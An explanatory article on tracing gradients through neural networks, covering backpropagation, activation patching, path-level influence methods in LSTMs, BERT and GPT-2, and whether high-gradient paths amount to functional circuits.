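# Tracing gradients through neural networks, and whether high-gradient paths are functional circuits

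## Gradients, computation graphs and circuits

Tracing gradients through a neural network is a way to find which of its internal parts produce a given output. A network computes its output through a long series of simple operations, each of which passes numbers to later ones. The gradient of the output with respect to one of these numbers is the rate at which the output would change if that number changed slightly. Researchers compute gradients throughout the network, follow the largest ones back from the output, and propose that the connected parts along these paths are the mechanism that produces the output. Such a mechanism is usually called a circuit.

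The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms people can understand. Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Many use GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is weak by present standards but small enough to test part by part.

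### The network as a graph

A computation graph has a node for each operation and an edge wherever the result of one operation is an input to another. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the function $f(x, y) = e^x + (x - y)y$, whose graph contains an exponential, a subtraction, a multiplication and a final addition. A forward pass assigns values to the inputs and computes each node in order, ending with the output. With $x = 0$ and $y = 2$, the exponential gives 1, the subtraction −2, the multiplication −4, and the output is −3.

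Every edge also has a local derivative, which is the rate at which the receiving operation's result changes with the value arriving along that edge while its other inputs stay fixed. The edge from the subtraction into the multiplication has local derivative $y$, which is 2 here. Labelling every edge with its local derivative turns the computation graph into the gradient graph. The labels depend on the inputs, so the same network has a different gradient graph for each prompt.

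Backpropagation combines the local derivatives by applying the chain rule backwards from the output, where the gradient is 1. At each node, it multiplies the node's gradient by the local derivative of each incoming edge and passes the product back along that edge. Where a value feeds several operations, it adds the products. In the example, $x$ feeds two operations. The route through the exponential contributes 1 and the route through the subtraction and the multiplication contributes 2, so the gradient with respect to $x$ is 3. Raising $x$ by 0.01 therefore raises the output by about 0.03. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every node in the graph, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of edges.

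However, a gradient is a local quantity. If the rate stayed at 3, raising $x$ from 0 to 2 would add 6 to the output. The true increase is about 10.4, because the exponential gets steeper as $x$ increases.

The gradients discussed here are mostly derivatives of an output score with respect to activations, the values that internal nodes take on one particular input. They are used only for analysis, and the weights stay fixed. In training, by contrast, the optimiser changes the weights using the gradient of an error measure with respect to them.

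### What gradients pass through in a transformer

A transformer language model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Inside the model each token position carries a vector, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. One layer makes two additions:

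$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x^{\text{out}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The plain $x$ and $x^{\text{mid}}$ on the right are skip connections. A gradient flowing back from the output crosses a skip connection unchanged, while a second copy goes through the attention or MLP block and is multiplied by the local derivatives there. Since later layers take the full sum as input, each component has an edge to every component in the layers after it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) therefore counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers.

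Attention heads move information from one token position to another. A head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position up to and including it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{x_i W_Q (X W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

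where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $X$ stacks those vectors, the $W$ matrices are learned and $d_h$ is the width of the head. Queries and keys determine the attention weights $a_{ij}$, that is, where the head reads from. Values determine what it copies. A gradient going back through a head therefore splits between queries, keys and values. The route through the values is linear once the attention weights are fixed, while the routes through queries and keys cross the softmax and are not.

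An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix: $\text{MLP}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$. Each value after $g$ is a neuron. The local derivative at a neuron is the slope of $g$ at the neuron's input, which is close to zero for some inputs.

A normalisation step also precedes each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. (Llama 2 and other newer models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction.) The divisor depends on the whole vector, so a change in one component's output slightly rescales what later blocks receive from all the others. Analysts often treat the divisor as a constant, and Ferrando and colleagues explain that this reduces the step to a matrix multiplication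 plus a fixed offset.

### Circuits and the tasks used to find them

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the computation graph that is responsible for some behaviour. The researcher chooses how fine-grained the graph is. Its components can be whole attention heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or learned features, which are directions in activation space that represent some recognisable property. Researchers can read and replace the output of any of these components.

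Definitions of a circuit differ on whether it must be as small as possible. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) requires a minimal subgraph that suffices for the task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that much of the literature tests only whether the subgraph suffices. Both definitions refer to behaviour, so calling a connected set of components with high gradient scores a circuit, rather than just a traced subgraph, requires evidence that it carries out the task.

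To study a behaviour, researchers need a way of switching it on and off and a number that records the change. They write matched pairs of prompts. The clean input calls for the behaviour, and the corrupted input differs from it only in the information under study. The metric is the single number to explain, usually a comparison between a right and a wrong answer. Three tasks recur throughout the literature, here in the versions that Hanna and colleagues (2024) use:

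| Task | Clean input | Corrupted input | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" (expected: "are") | "The key on the cabinet" | Probability of verbs that agree with the clean subject, minus probability of verbs that do not |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (expected: "Mary") | The second "John" becomes a third name, such as "Sally" | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
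| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" (expected: 42 or higher) | The start year becomes 1701 | Probability of end years after 41, minus probability of years up to 41 |

GPT-2 small can do these tasks, which is necessary for studying how it does them. On IOI, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 on a single prompt makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". On Greater-Than, Hanna and colleagues (2023) found a mean probability difference of 81.7%, on a scale from −100% to 100%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses IOI because the answer is a single token, the template varies in controlled ways, and earlier circuit work is available for comparison.

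The choice of corrupted input limits what an experiment can find. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" singles out the components that process the landmark. Components that detect that the sentence is in English behave the same on both prompts, so the experiment does not reveal them.

The results also depend on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because each component adds its output to the residual stream and so, ignoring normalisation, adds a fixed amount to the difference. In contrast, adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference also ignores components that favour both names equally. However, it can rise just because the wrong answer's logit fell, so they advise checking the separate logits as well.

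### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution and lets the rest of the network run. The simplest form sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network depend on the component's usual average. They instead replaced each output with its mean over sentences containing three unrelated names. This mean ablation removes information about which name appeared but keeps the information that a name was there.

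Activation patching replaces a component's output with the value it had on another specific input. The experimenter runs the network on the corrupted input and saves the activations, then runs it on the clean input, overwrites one component with its saved value, lets everything downstream recompute, and reads off the metric. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a component's contribution through exactly this experiment. For a component $n$ and metric $M$ the effect is

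$$I(n) = M\big(x_{\text{clean}};\ n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{corrupted}})\big) - M(x_{\text{clean}})$$

If patching one head on an IOI prompt lowered the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.5, that head's effect would be −1. The effect is averaged over many prompt pairs, and the absolute value of the average is taken.

Patching also works in the opposite direction, from clean to corrupted. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, patched a vision transformer that classified sounds from their spectrograms. They copied the first MLP layer's output from a run on a vacuum-cleaner recording into a run on the sound of rain. The vacuum-cleaner logit rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the classification flipped.

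Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions of patching test different things. Patching corrupted values into a clean run shows whether the network needs a component to maintain the behaviour, while patching clean values into a corrupted run shows whether the component is enough to restore it. If an output depends on A and B together, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. An experimenter who only restored components one at a time would therefore miss both.

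Activation patching is the field's causal reference because it changes a component and measures the effect. Methods that only observe a network can't guarantee that what they find affects its behaviour. Hanna and colleagues (2023) point out that probes, small models trained to extract information from activations, sometimes extract information with no bearing on the network's behaviour. Gradients also count as observational under Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's division between observation and intervention. Hanna and colleagues (2024) call patching scores the ground truth that gradient scores are meant to approximate. That term is a little strong, since other heads can compensate for an ablated one and make it look unimportant, but no better standard is in general use.

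The drawback is that each component needs its own forward pass for each prompt pair. This is manageable for the 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small but slow for its 32,491 edges. For the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Their gradient-based estimate, attribution patching, scores all the nodes with two forward passes and one backward pass, and this reduction in computation is the main reason for using gradients here.

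### Sensitivity and causal contribution

Gradients and patching measure different quantities. A gradient measures how sensitive the metric is to a small change in a component's value. Patching measures the component's causal contribution, which is how much the prediction differs when the component has its actual value on this input instead of its value on the corrupted input. Whether high-gradient paths are functional circuits depends largely on how far we can infer contribution from sensitivity.

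Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference between sensitivity and contribution with two investments whose total value in ten years is $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The total is far more sensitive to $x_2$, but if somebody puts 1,000 into the first investment and 10 into the second, the first supplies 1,050 of the final capital and the second only 100. According to *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), the two quantities also have different units, because sensitivity is output per unit of input and contribution is an amount of output. The same work gives the example of $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$. When both inputs are zero, the gradient is 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, although the cosine term supplies the entire output.

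Unlike sensitivity, contribution requires a point of comparison. A component may have a large gradient but the same activation on the clean and corrupted inputs, so patching it replaces a value with itself and changes nothing. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) notes that estimating a change in the output requires multiplying the gradient by the input or by the change in the input. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two activations, so it correctly gives a score of zero to a component whose activation is unchanged.

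Multiplying the gradient by a difference in the input does not help where the gradient is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off. On the level part the gradient is zero, so the product is also zero, even though the variable accounts for the whole rise.

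## Following the gradient along individual paths

Backpropagation gives each node in a network a single gradient, which combines every route from that node to the output. Two nodes can have the same gradient even if one acts through a single attention head and the other through hundreds of small routes. To learn how a node affects the output, researchers therefore split its gradient into the contribution from each route.

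### The gradient as a sum over paths

A path from a node $v_i$ to the output $v_N$ is a chain of connected edges, and its path gradient is the product of the local derivatives along the chain. Du and colleagues start from a result that Friedrich Bauer published in 1974, which states that the gradient is the sum of all the path gradients:

$$\frac{dv_N}{dv_i} = \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}(i,N)} \ \prod_{(j,k) \in p} \frac{dv_k}{dv_j}$$

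Here $\mathcal{P}(i,N)$ is the set of paths from $v_i$ to the output, and each $(j,k)$ is an edge on the path. The formula follows from the chain rule. If $v_i$ feeds several nodes $v_k$, its gradient is

$$\frac{dv_N}{dv_i} = \sum_k \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial v_i}\,\frac{dv_N}{dv_k}$$

The last factor is the gradient at a node closer to the output, so the same rule applies to it. If we repeat this step until every chain reaches the output, where the gradient is 1, and then multiply out the brackets, we get one product for each path.

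Take the earlier function $f(x,y) = e^x + (x-y)y$, now at $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$. The subtraction gives 0.5, the multiplication gives 0.25, and the output is about 2.97. The variable $y$ has two paths to the output:

| Path from $y$ | Local derivatives | Path gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, multiplication, addition | −1, 0.5, 1 | −0.5 |
| Multiplication, addition | 0.5, 1 | +0.5 |

The total gradient is zero, which matches direct differentiation ($x - 2y = 0$), but both paths affect the output. Lowering $y$ to 0.4 only in the subtraction raises the output by 0.05, and lowering it only in the multiplication reduces the output by 0.05. Such cancellation is one source of error in gradient scores, and it can't be detected from the total gradient alone.

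Listing the paths quickly becomes impractical. Each block in a transformer has a skip connection around it, so each block at least doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks (12 attention and 12 MLP), which gives $2^{24}$, or about 17 million paths, before counting heads, neurons and token positions separately. Backpropagation avoids listing them by using $ac + bc = (a+b)c$. Where two paths share a final stretch $c$, it adds $a$ and $b$ first, then multiplies by $c$ once. This is fast, but it doesn't give the separate products $ac$ and $bc$ for the two paths.

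### Influential neurons in an image classifier

Path tracing grew out of a measure for single neurons. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, cut a network in two at a chosen layer. The lower part $h$ turns the input $x$ into the layer's activations $z$, and the upper part $g$ turns those activations into the number under study. The internal influence of neuron $j$ is the gradient at that neuron, averaged over a distribution of inputs $P$:

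$$\chi_j = \int \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{h(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

The researcher chooses both $g$ and $P$. If $P$ is a single image, the formula reduces to an ordinary gradient. If $P$ covers all images of one class, the formula identifies neurons that matter for the class in general. For $g$, Leino and colleagues used the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible". In VGG16, an image-classification network, the most influential unit for this difference covered the region showing the car's hard top.

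They then tested whether the influential neurons were enough to recognise a class. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, they kept those with the strongest positive and negative influence, set the others to zero, and measured the proportion of the class's images that the reduced network recognised. For chainsaws this was 0.71, compared with 0.14 for the full network and 0.21 when they chose neurons by average activation instead. Influence did better than activation on all five classes they tried. As few as 1% of the neurons could match the full network on a class.

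This is good evidence that gradients pick out relevant neurons better than activation levels do. The improvement over the full network is weaker evidence, because Leino and colleagues tried many settings for how many neurons to keep and reported the best. The test also doesn't show how a neuron affects the output, since $\chi_j$ sums over every path from the neuron to $g$.

### Influence paths in an LSTM

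Lu, Mardziel and colleagues separated those paths in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020). An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time. Each layer carries a vector called the cell state from word to word, and gates with values between 0 and 1 control what enters it, what stays and what leaves. The model had two layers of 650 units and was trained on Wikipedia articles. The task was subject-verb agreement after phrases such as "the boys behind the tree", where the verb should be "run" rather than "runs". The metric was the correct verb form's score minus the wrong form's score.

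To isolate grammatical number, they took the midpoint between a noun's singular and plural embeddings as a neutral version of the noun. They computed gradients at points along the straight line from the neutral sentence to the real one and averaged them, as in the method called integrated gradients. The influence of a source node $s$ on the metric $t$ then splits into one term per path:

$$\chi_s = \sum_{p} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,g_p(x)\,\big]$$

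where $p$ runs over all paths from $s$ to $t$, $g_p(x)$ is the path gradient of $p$ at input $x$, and $D$ is the uniform distribution over that line. Multiplying by the difference between the real and the neutral embedding turns each sensitivity into a contribution. The contributions of all paths add up to the change in the metric between the two sentences.

With gates and states as nodes, the graph was small enough to score every path. In all the sentence types, the same path had the largest positive contribution. It runs from the subject through the first layer into the cell state of the second layer, and stays there from word to word until the verb is due. Its share of the total positive contribution fell steeply as more words came between subject and verb:

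| Words between subject and verb | Number of paths | Share, singular subject | Share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| Prepositional phrase | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
| Prepositional phrase and adverb | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

If all 41,561 paths contributed equally, each would have a share of about 0.002%, so 3% is a large share for one path. The other paths still account for 97% of the positive contribution, and Lu and colleagues expected the one path's share to fall further in longer sentences.

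The separate paths also helped explain the model's errors. An attractor is a noun, such as "tree", that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. The attractor's influence took the equivalent path and pushed towards the wrong verb form, while the subject's main path remained the largest positive one. Lu and colleagues concluded that the model goes wrong when the attractor's contribution outweighs the subject's, not because it has lost track of the subject.

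Two intervention results show that the path is important. When Lu and colleagues divided its second-layer stretch into 650 single-neuron paths, neurons 125 and 337 stood out, the same two that an earlier ablation study of the model had identified. They also replaced activations off the path with their average values. On sentences with a prepositional phrase, the subject's path alone gave 70% accuracy, compared with 87% for the full model and 50% for guessing. Removing only that path reduced accuracy to 51%. But the path on its own recovers only about half of the model's advantage over guessing, so their conclusion that the other paths contribute insignificantly by comparison is too strong.

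### Influence patterns in BERT

BERT is a transformer that reads a whole sentence with one word masked and predicts the missing word. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) represents it with two graphs. The embedding-level graph has one node for each token position in each layer, and at least $10^6$ paths for a typical sentence. The attention-level graph adds nodes for the attention heads and for the skip connections around them, which raises the number to at least $10^{11}$. With this many paths, it was not possible to score every one, as had been done for the LSTM.

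They therefore scored sets of paths. A pattern $\pi$ is a sequence of nodes $[\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots]$, and it stands for every path that passes through those nodes in that order, by whatever route in between. The total influence of these paths is

$$\mathcal{I}(x, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[\ \prod_{i} \frac{\partial \pi_i(z)}{\partial \pi_{i-1}(z)}\right]$$

Each factor is now a full gradient between two nodes that may lie far apart, so ordinary backpropagation can compute it. A search called guided pattern refinement narrows the pattern one node at a time:

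1. Start with the pattern $[s, t]$, where $s$ is an input word and $t$ is the metric. This covers every path from the word to the metric.
2. For each token position in the first layer, insert its node $e$ and compute the influence of $[s, e, t]$. Keep the node that gives the largest value.
3. Repeat this in the next layer, with the nodes chosen so far held fixed, until every layer has one node. The result is an embedding-level pattern.
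4. Between each pair of neighbouring nodes, compare the attention heads and the skip connection in the same way and keep the most influential. The result is a single path through the attention-level graph.

If a word's total influence is negative, the search looks for the most negative route instead.

The search is greedy, so it can miss the best path. Suppose that node A leads to the output by two paths with influence 0.3 each, and node B by one path with influence 0.5. The search chooses A because its total is 0.6, and so ends with a path of influence 0.3 instead of 0.5. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that the search might not find the best path. For each of 100 patterns from the search, they drew 1,000 random alternatives, and on average fewer than one in 1,000 had more influence than the pattern. This shows that the search does better than chance, but gives little assurance that its result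 is the best of $10^{11}$ paths.

On six grammar tasks and a sentiment task, skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes in the attention-level patterns, compared with about 11% expected from choosing at random among eight heads and one skip connection. In agreement sentences, the subject's influence typically stayed at the subject's position through most of the network, and then one attention head in the last layer moved it to the masked verb. Attention weights cover only the routes through the heads, so tracing information flow from them alone misses the skip connections.

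Part of the result comes from how transformers work, though, since only the skip connection passes the gradient on unchanged. The search also compares the skip connection with each head separately, so it could choose the skip connection even when eight heads together carry more influence. Lu and colleagues' ablation test offers some reassurance, since swapping the skip connections for all the heads in their layers left accuracy close to guessing.

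The patterns also suggested how BERT uses particular words. In sentences of the form "the farmer that the guards like [is/are] young", the word "that" had the same route to the verb as the subject when the subject was singular. When the subject was plural, the route from "that" joined the subject's position in the second-to-last layer through a different head. Lu and colleagues suggest that BERT treats "that" as a singular pronoun when this happens to give the right answer. They call such readings speculative and say they need more quantitative work.

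### Finding the top path exactly

Du and colleagues found a way to get the strongest path without listing paths or searching greedily. They observed that backpropagation is efficient because multiplication distributes over addition, and that other pairs of operations have the same property. A set of values with two such operations, $\oplus$ and $\otimes$, is called a semiring. Both operations must be associative and have an identity element, like 0 for addition and 1 for multiplication. In addition, $\oplus$ must be commutative and $\otimes$ must distribute over $\oplus$. Combining any value with the identity of $\oplus$ through $\otimes$ must give that identity, just as multiplying by 0 gives 0. *The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting* (2025) traces the idea to work on weighted automata in 1961, long before its use on neural networks.

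Substituting the new operations into the sum over paths gives

$$\bigoplus_{p \in \mathcal{P}(i,N)} \ \bigotimes_{(j,k) \in p} \frac{dv_k}{dv_j}$$

Multiplying the derivatives along each path and adding the products over all paths gives the ordinary gradient. Taking the maximum of the products instead gives the largest path gradient, $\max_p \prod_{(j,k) \in p} dv_k/dv_j$. One backward pass computes this maximum in time proportional to the number of edges, and pointers stored during the pass recover the path.

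Multiplying path gradients by a negative derivative reverses their order. For example, multiplying 2 and 3 by −1 makes −2 the larger value. Du and colleagues therefore store both the most positive and the most negative path gradient at each node, and swap them when an edge has a negative derivative. In the worked example, $y$ has a most positive value of +0.5 and a most negative value of −0.5, although its total gradient is zero.

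The method does not work for the influence patterns in BERT, because those average the product of derivatives over many inputs. The best continuation from a node can differ from one input to the next, so a single backward pass cannot find the best path for the average. Researchers can find the exact top path for a single input, but only an approximate one for an averaged gradient. The exact method was also slow, and could take several minutes for a single sentence on a six-layer BERT. Du and colleagues had to write their own differentiation library for it.

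They checked the method on FirstTokenRepeatedOnce, a task with an obvious solution. The model gets a list of ten numbers and must decide whether the first one appears again. They trained a transformer with one layer, 16 dimensions and two attention heads until it was always right on the validation data. Since the task requires comparing the first number with the others, they expected the top path to use the query of the first token and the keys of the rest. It did, and the largest values passed through the key of the repeated token.

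Du and colleagues take this as validation that gradient flow reflects a component's importance. The experiment shows only that the gradient agrees with their expectation of which branch matters. They did not replace the keys or queries and measure the change in the answer. A trained network could also solve the task another way, for example by having the repeated token query the first one.

Du and colleagues then applied the method to subject-verb agreement in BERT, using 670 sentences with attractors. For subjects, the top path mostly followed the skip connections until the last layer, where it went entirely through attention, with 76% of the subject's gradient passing through the keys. Across all tokens, the top path mostly followed the skip connections in every layer, and the remainder was more evenly divided between keys and values. They suggest that the model depends on giving the subject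 the right amount of attention, because a token's key affects how strongly the masked position attends to it.

The skip-connection result matches the earlier one from influence patterns, but the two studies are not fully independent because both used gradients on a BERT model with six layers and eight heads.

### How widely the gradient spreads

The top path gives no indication of how much of the gradient lies elsewhere. To measure this, Du and colleagues compute the entropy of the paths. Write $g(p)$ for the gradient of path $p$ and $Z = \sum_p |g(p)|$ for the total of the absolute values. Each path's share is then $|g(p)|/Z$, and the path entropy is

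$$H = -\sum_p \frac{|g(p)|}{Z} \log \frac{|g(p)|}{Z}$$

The entropy is zero when one path carries all of the gradient and largest when all paths have equal shares. In the worked example, $y$ has two paths with gradients of size 0.5, so its entropy is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The variable $x$ has path gradients of about 2.72 and 0.5, and its entropy is lower, about 0.43, because one path dominates.

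A semiring of number pairs makes this quantity computable in one backward pass. Each edge with derivative $w$ gets the pair $\langle |w|,\ |w| \log |w| \rangle$, with the operations

$$\langle a,b\rangle \oplus \langle c,d\rangle = \langle a+c,\ b+d\rangle, \qquad \langle a,b\rangle \otimes \langle c,d\rangle = \langle ac,\ ad+bc\rangle$$

Combining two edges with derivatives of size $u$ and $w$ gives the two-edge path a pair of the same form, $\langle uw,\ uw\log(uw)\rangle$. Summing these pairs over all paths gives $Z$ and $S = \sum_p |g(p)| \log |g(p)|$, and the entropy is $\log Z - S/Z$.

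Du and colleagues predicted that harder tasks would have higher path entropy, since a model might need more of its paths to solve them. They trained two-layer transformers on a range of artificial tasks and measured each task's difficulty by how much data the model needed to learn it. The results contradicted the prediction. Among tasks with two possible answers, entropy tended to fall as difficulty rose. For a family of counting tasks, it seemed to fall and then rise again. In BERT, among sentences of similar length, entropy had almost no relation to the number of attractors.

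Entropy did rise with sentence length and network width, as expected when more paths share the gradient. High entropy therefore shows that the gradient is spread over many paths, but not that the computation is difficult or involves more steps.

### What a single path leaves out

The BERT study by Lu and colleagues gives the clearest figures on how much influence a single path can leave out. In the grammar tasks, the attention-level patterns for words that favoured the correct answer contained fewer than two in every million paths. These patterns accounted for between 14% and 21% of those words' influence, a large share for so few paths, but most of the influence lay outside them. In the sentiment task, which used a larger model, the patterns accounted for about 1%.

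Even these percentages may overstate the chosen path's importance, because they compare its influence with the word's net influence, after opposing paths have cancelled. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) scores all 16,384 paths in an image-processing network and finds that the sum of their absolute contributions was typically 6.2 times the net output.

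Choosing a component by its strongest path can also select the wrong one. Suppose 100 paths with a gradient of 0.01 each pass through one attention head, and a single path with a gradient of 0.02 passes through another. The strongest path runs through the second head, but the total gradient through the first is 50 times as large.

Many circuits also don't fit on a single path. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small contains 26 attention heads, but a path can cross at most one head in each of the model's 12 layers. Within a single head, the attention weight depends on a query and a key together, but a path enters through only one of them. Du and colleagues propose tracking the strongest $k$ paths in future work. This would include parallel routes, though with $10^{11}$ paths the choice of $k$ would matter a great deal.

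### Path tracing in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly traces learned features instead of whole heads and layers. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 report from Anthropic, replaces a language model's MLP layers with a transcoder, a component trained to imitate them using features that are easier to interpret. It then graphs how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the output. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a similar graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, using a greedy search backwards from the logits along the strongest connections.

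With transcoders in place, only the softmax in attention and the normalisation steps still prevent simple path calculations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how researchers remove both obstacles by holding the attention weights and the normalisation fixed at their values for the prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear, and the gradient gives it exactly. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same approach to diffusion models, where a source's contribution is its activation multiplied by a weight that stays constant for the given input. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce gets its own node in the graph, so it remains visible.

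*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* acknowledges that, in exchange for this exactness, the graph leaves out any effect a feature has by changing where attention goes. In Du and colleagues' experiment, 76% of the subject's last-layer gradient passed through the keys, which affect the output only by changing the attention weights. A graph with fixed attention weights would omit that route.

Once the effects between nodes are linear, matrix algebra can add up all the paths, and there is no need to choose one. *SCAN* (2026), which uses such graphs to edit facts stored in language models, puts the direct effect of each node on each other node in a matrix $A$. An entry of $A^2$ multiplies the effects along two edges and adds over every possible node in the middle, so it covers all the two-step paths. $A^3$ covers the three-step paths, and so on. The total is

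$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

provided that the entries of $A$ are small enough for the series to converge. In a graph without loops the series always ends, because no path can be longer than the graph. Filling $A$ with the local derivatives of the worked example shows the connection with the ordinary gradient. For the effect of $y$ on the output, $A^2$ contributes +0.5 and $A^3$ contributes −0.5, and the total is again zero. The matrix solves the problem of counting paths, but it brings back the cancellation that separate paths had exposed.

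*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a similar sum for models that process images and text. Its nodes are tokens, including those the model generates while reasoning, and an adjustable constant sets the weight given to longer paths. The method shows which evidence an answer draws on, but not which heads or neurons are involved.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues chose to intervene on complete paths. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, follow a path from the input embedding to the logits and recompute each component along it. For a component $b$ that comes after $a$ on the path, the change in its output is

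$$\Delta m_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta m_a) - f_b(x_b)$$

where $x_b$ is the component's original input and $\Delta m_a$ is the change passed on by $a$. Only this change goes on to the next component on the path, while everything else keeps its original value. For a small change, $\Delta m_b$ is approximately the local derivative of $f_b$ multiplied by $\Delta m_a$. Repeating this along the path gives the path gradient multiplied by the initial change, so path gradients are a linear estimate of what the method measures directly.

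Effects measured along individual paths do not have to add up to the total effect. In the worked example, lowering $y$ to 0.4 changes the output by +0.05 along one path and −0.05 along the other, so the two effects sum to zero. Lowering it on both paths at once changes the output by −0.01, because the paths meet in a multiplication. Measuring paths one at a time can therefore miss effects that depend on two paths together.

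The number of paths also remains a problem. Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the logits and extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends, which can fail if a partial path combines complete paths with opposite effects. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but only 47.6% of its edges.

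They also entered the method in a 2025 shared task on locating circuits. The organisers' report, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), describes the method as scoring entire paths instead of individual edges. The benchmark required edge scores, so Brunello and colleagues scored each edge by adding up the scores of the paths that contain it. One of the benchmark's measures is the distance between the circuit's performance and the full model's, where zero is best. For indirect object identification, the distance was 0.02 in GPT-2 small, among the best results. In the larger Qwen-2.5 it was 0.57, not far below the 0.72 of a random selection, while a gradient-based method that scores edges reached 0.01. Brunello and colleagues think their search found too few edges in Qwen-2.5 because its additional layers create many more paths to examine.

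## From gradient size to estimated causal effect

Path gradients, like ordinary gradients, measure sensitivity, so ranking components by gradient size can put them in the wrong order. Suppose one neuron has a gradient of 5 and its activation differs by 0.01, while another has a gradient of 0.2 and a difference of 4. The first contributes about 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 to the change in the metric, and the second about 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The second neuron contributes about 16 times as much even though its gradient is 1/25 the size.

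### Rescaling a neuron

Gradient size also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale inside the network. A ReLU neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so dividing its input by 10 divides its output by 10. Suppose we divide all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias by 10, and multiply its outgoing weights by 10. The next layer receives exactly the same values as before, and the network computes the same function. The neuron's gradient, however, is now ten times as large:

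| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activation | 3 | 0.3 |
| Corrupted activation | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient | 0.4 | 4 |
| Gradient × change in activation | −0.8 | −0.8 |

We could move any ReLU neuron with a nonzero gradient to the top of a ranking by gradient size if we rescaled it by a large enough factor. A ranking by activation size has the same weakness, because rescaling in the opposite direction increases a nonzero activation. The product of the gradient and the activation stays the same in both cases.

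Attention heads in transformers can be rescaled in the same way. Dividing a head's value matrix by 10 and multiplying its output matrix by 10 leaves the head's output unchanged, but makes the gradients with respect to its values ten times as large. Rescaling GPT-2's MLP neurons preserves their output only approximately, because they use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU whose output is not exactly proportional to the scale of its input.

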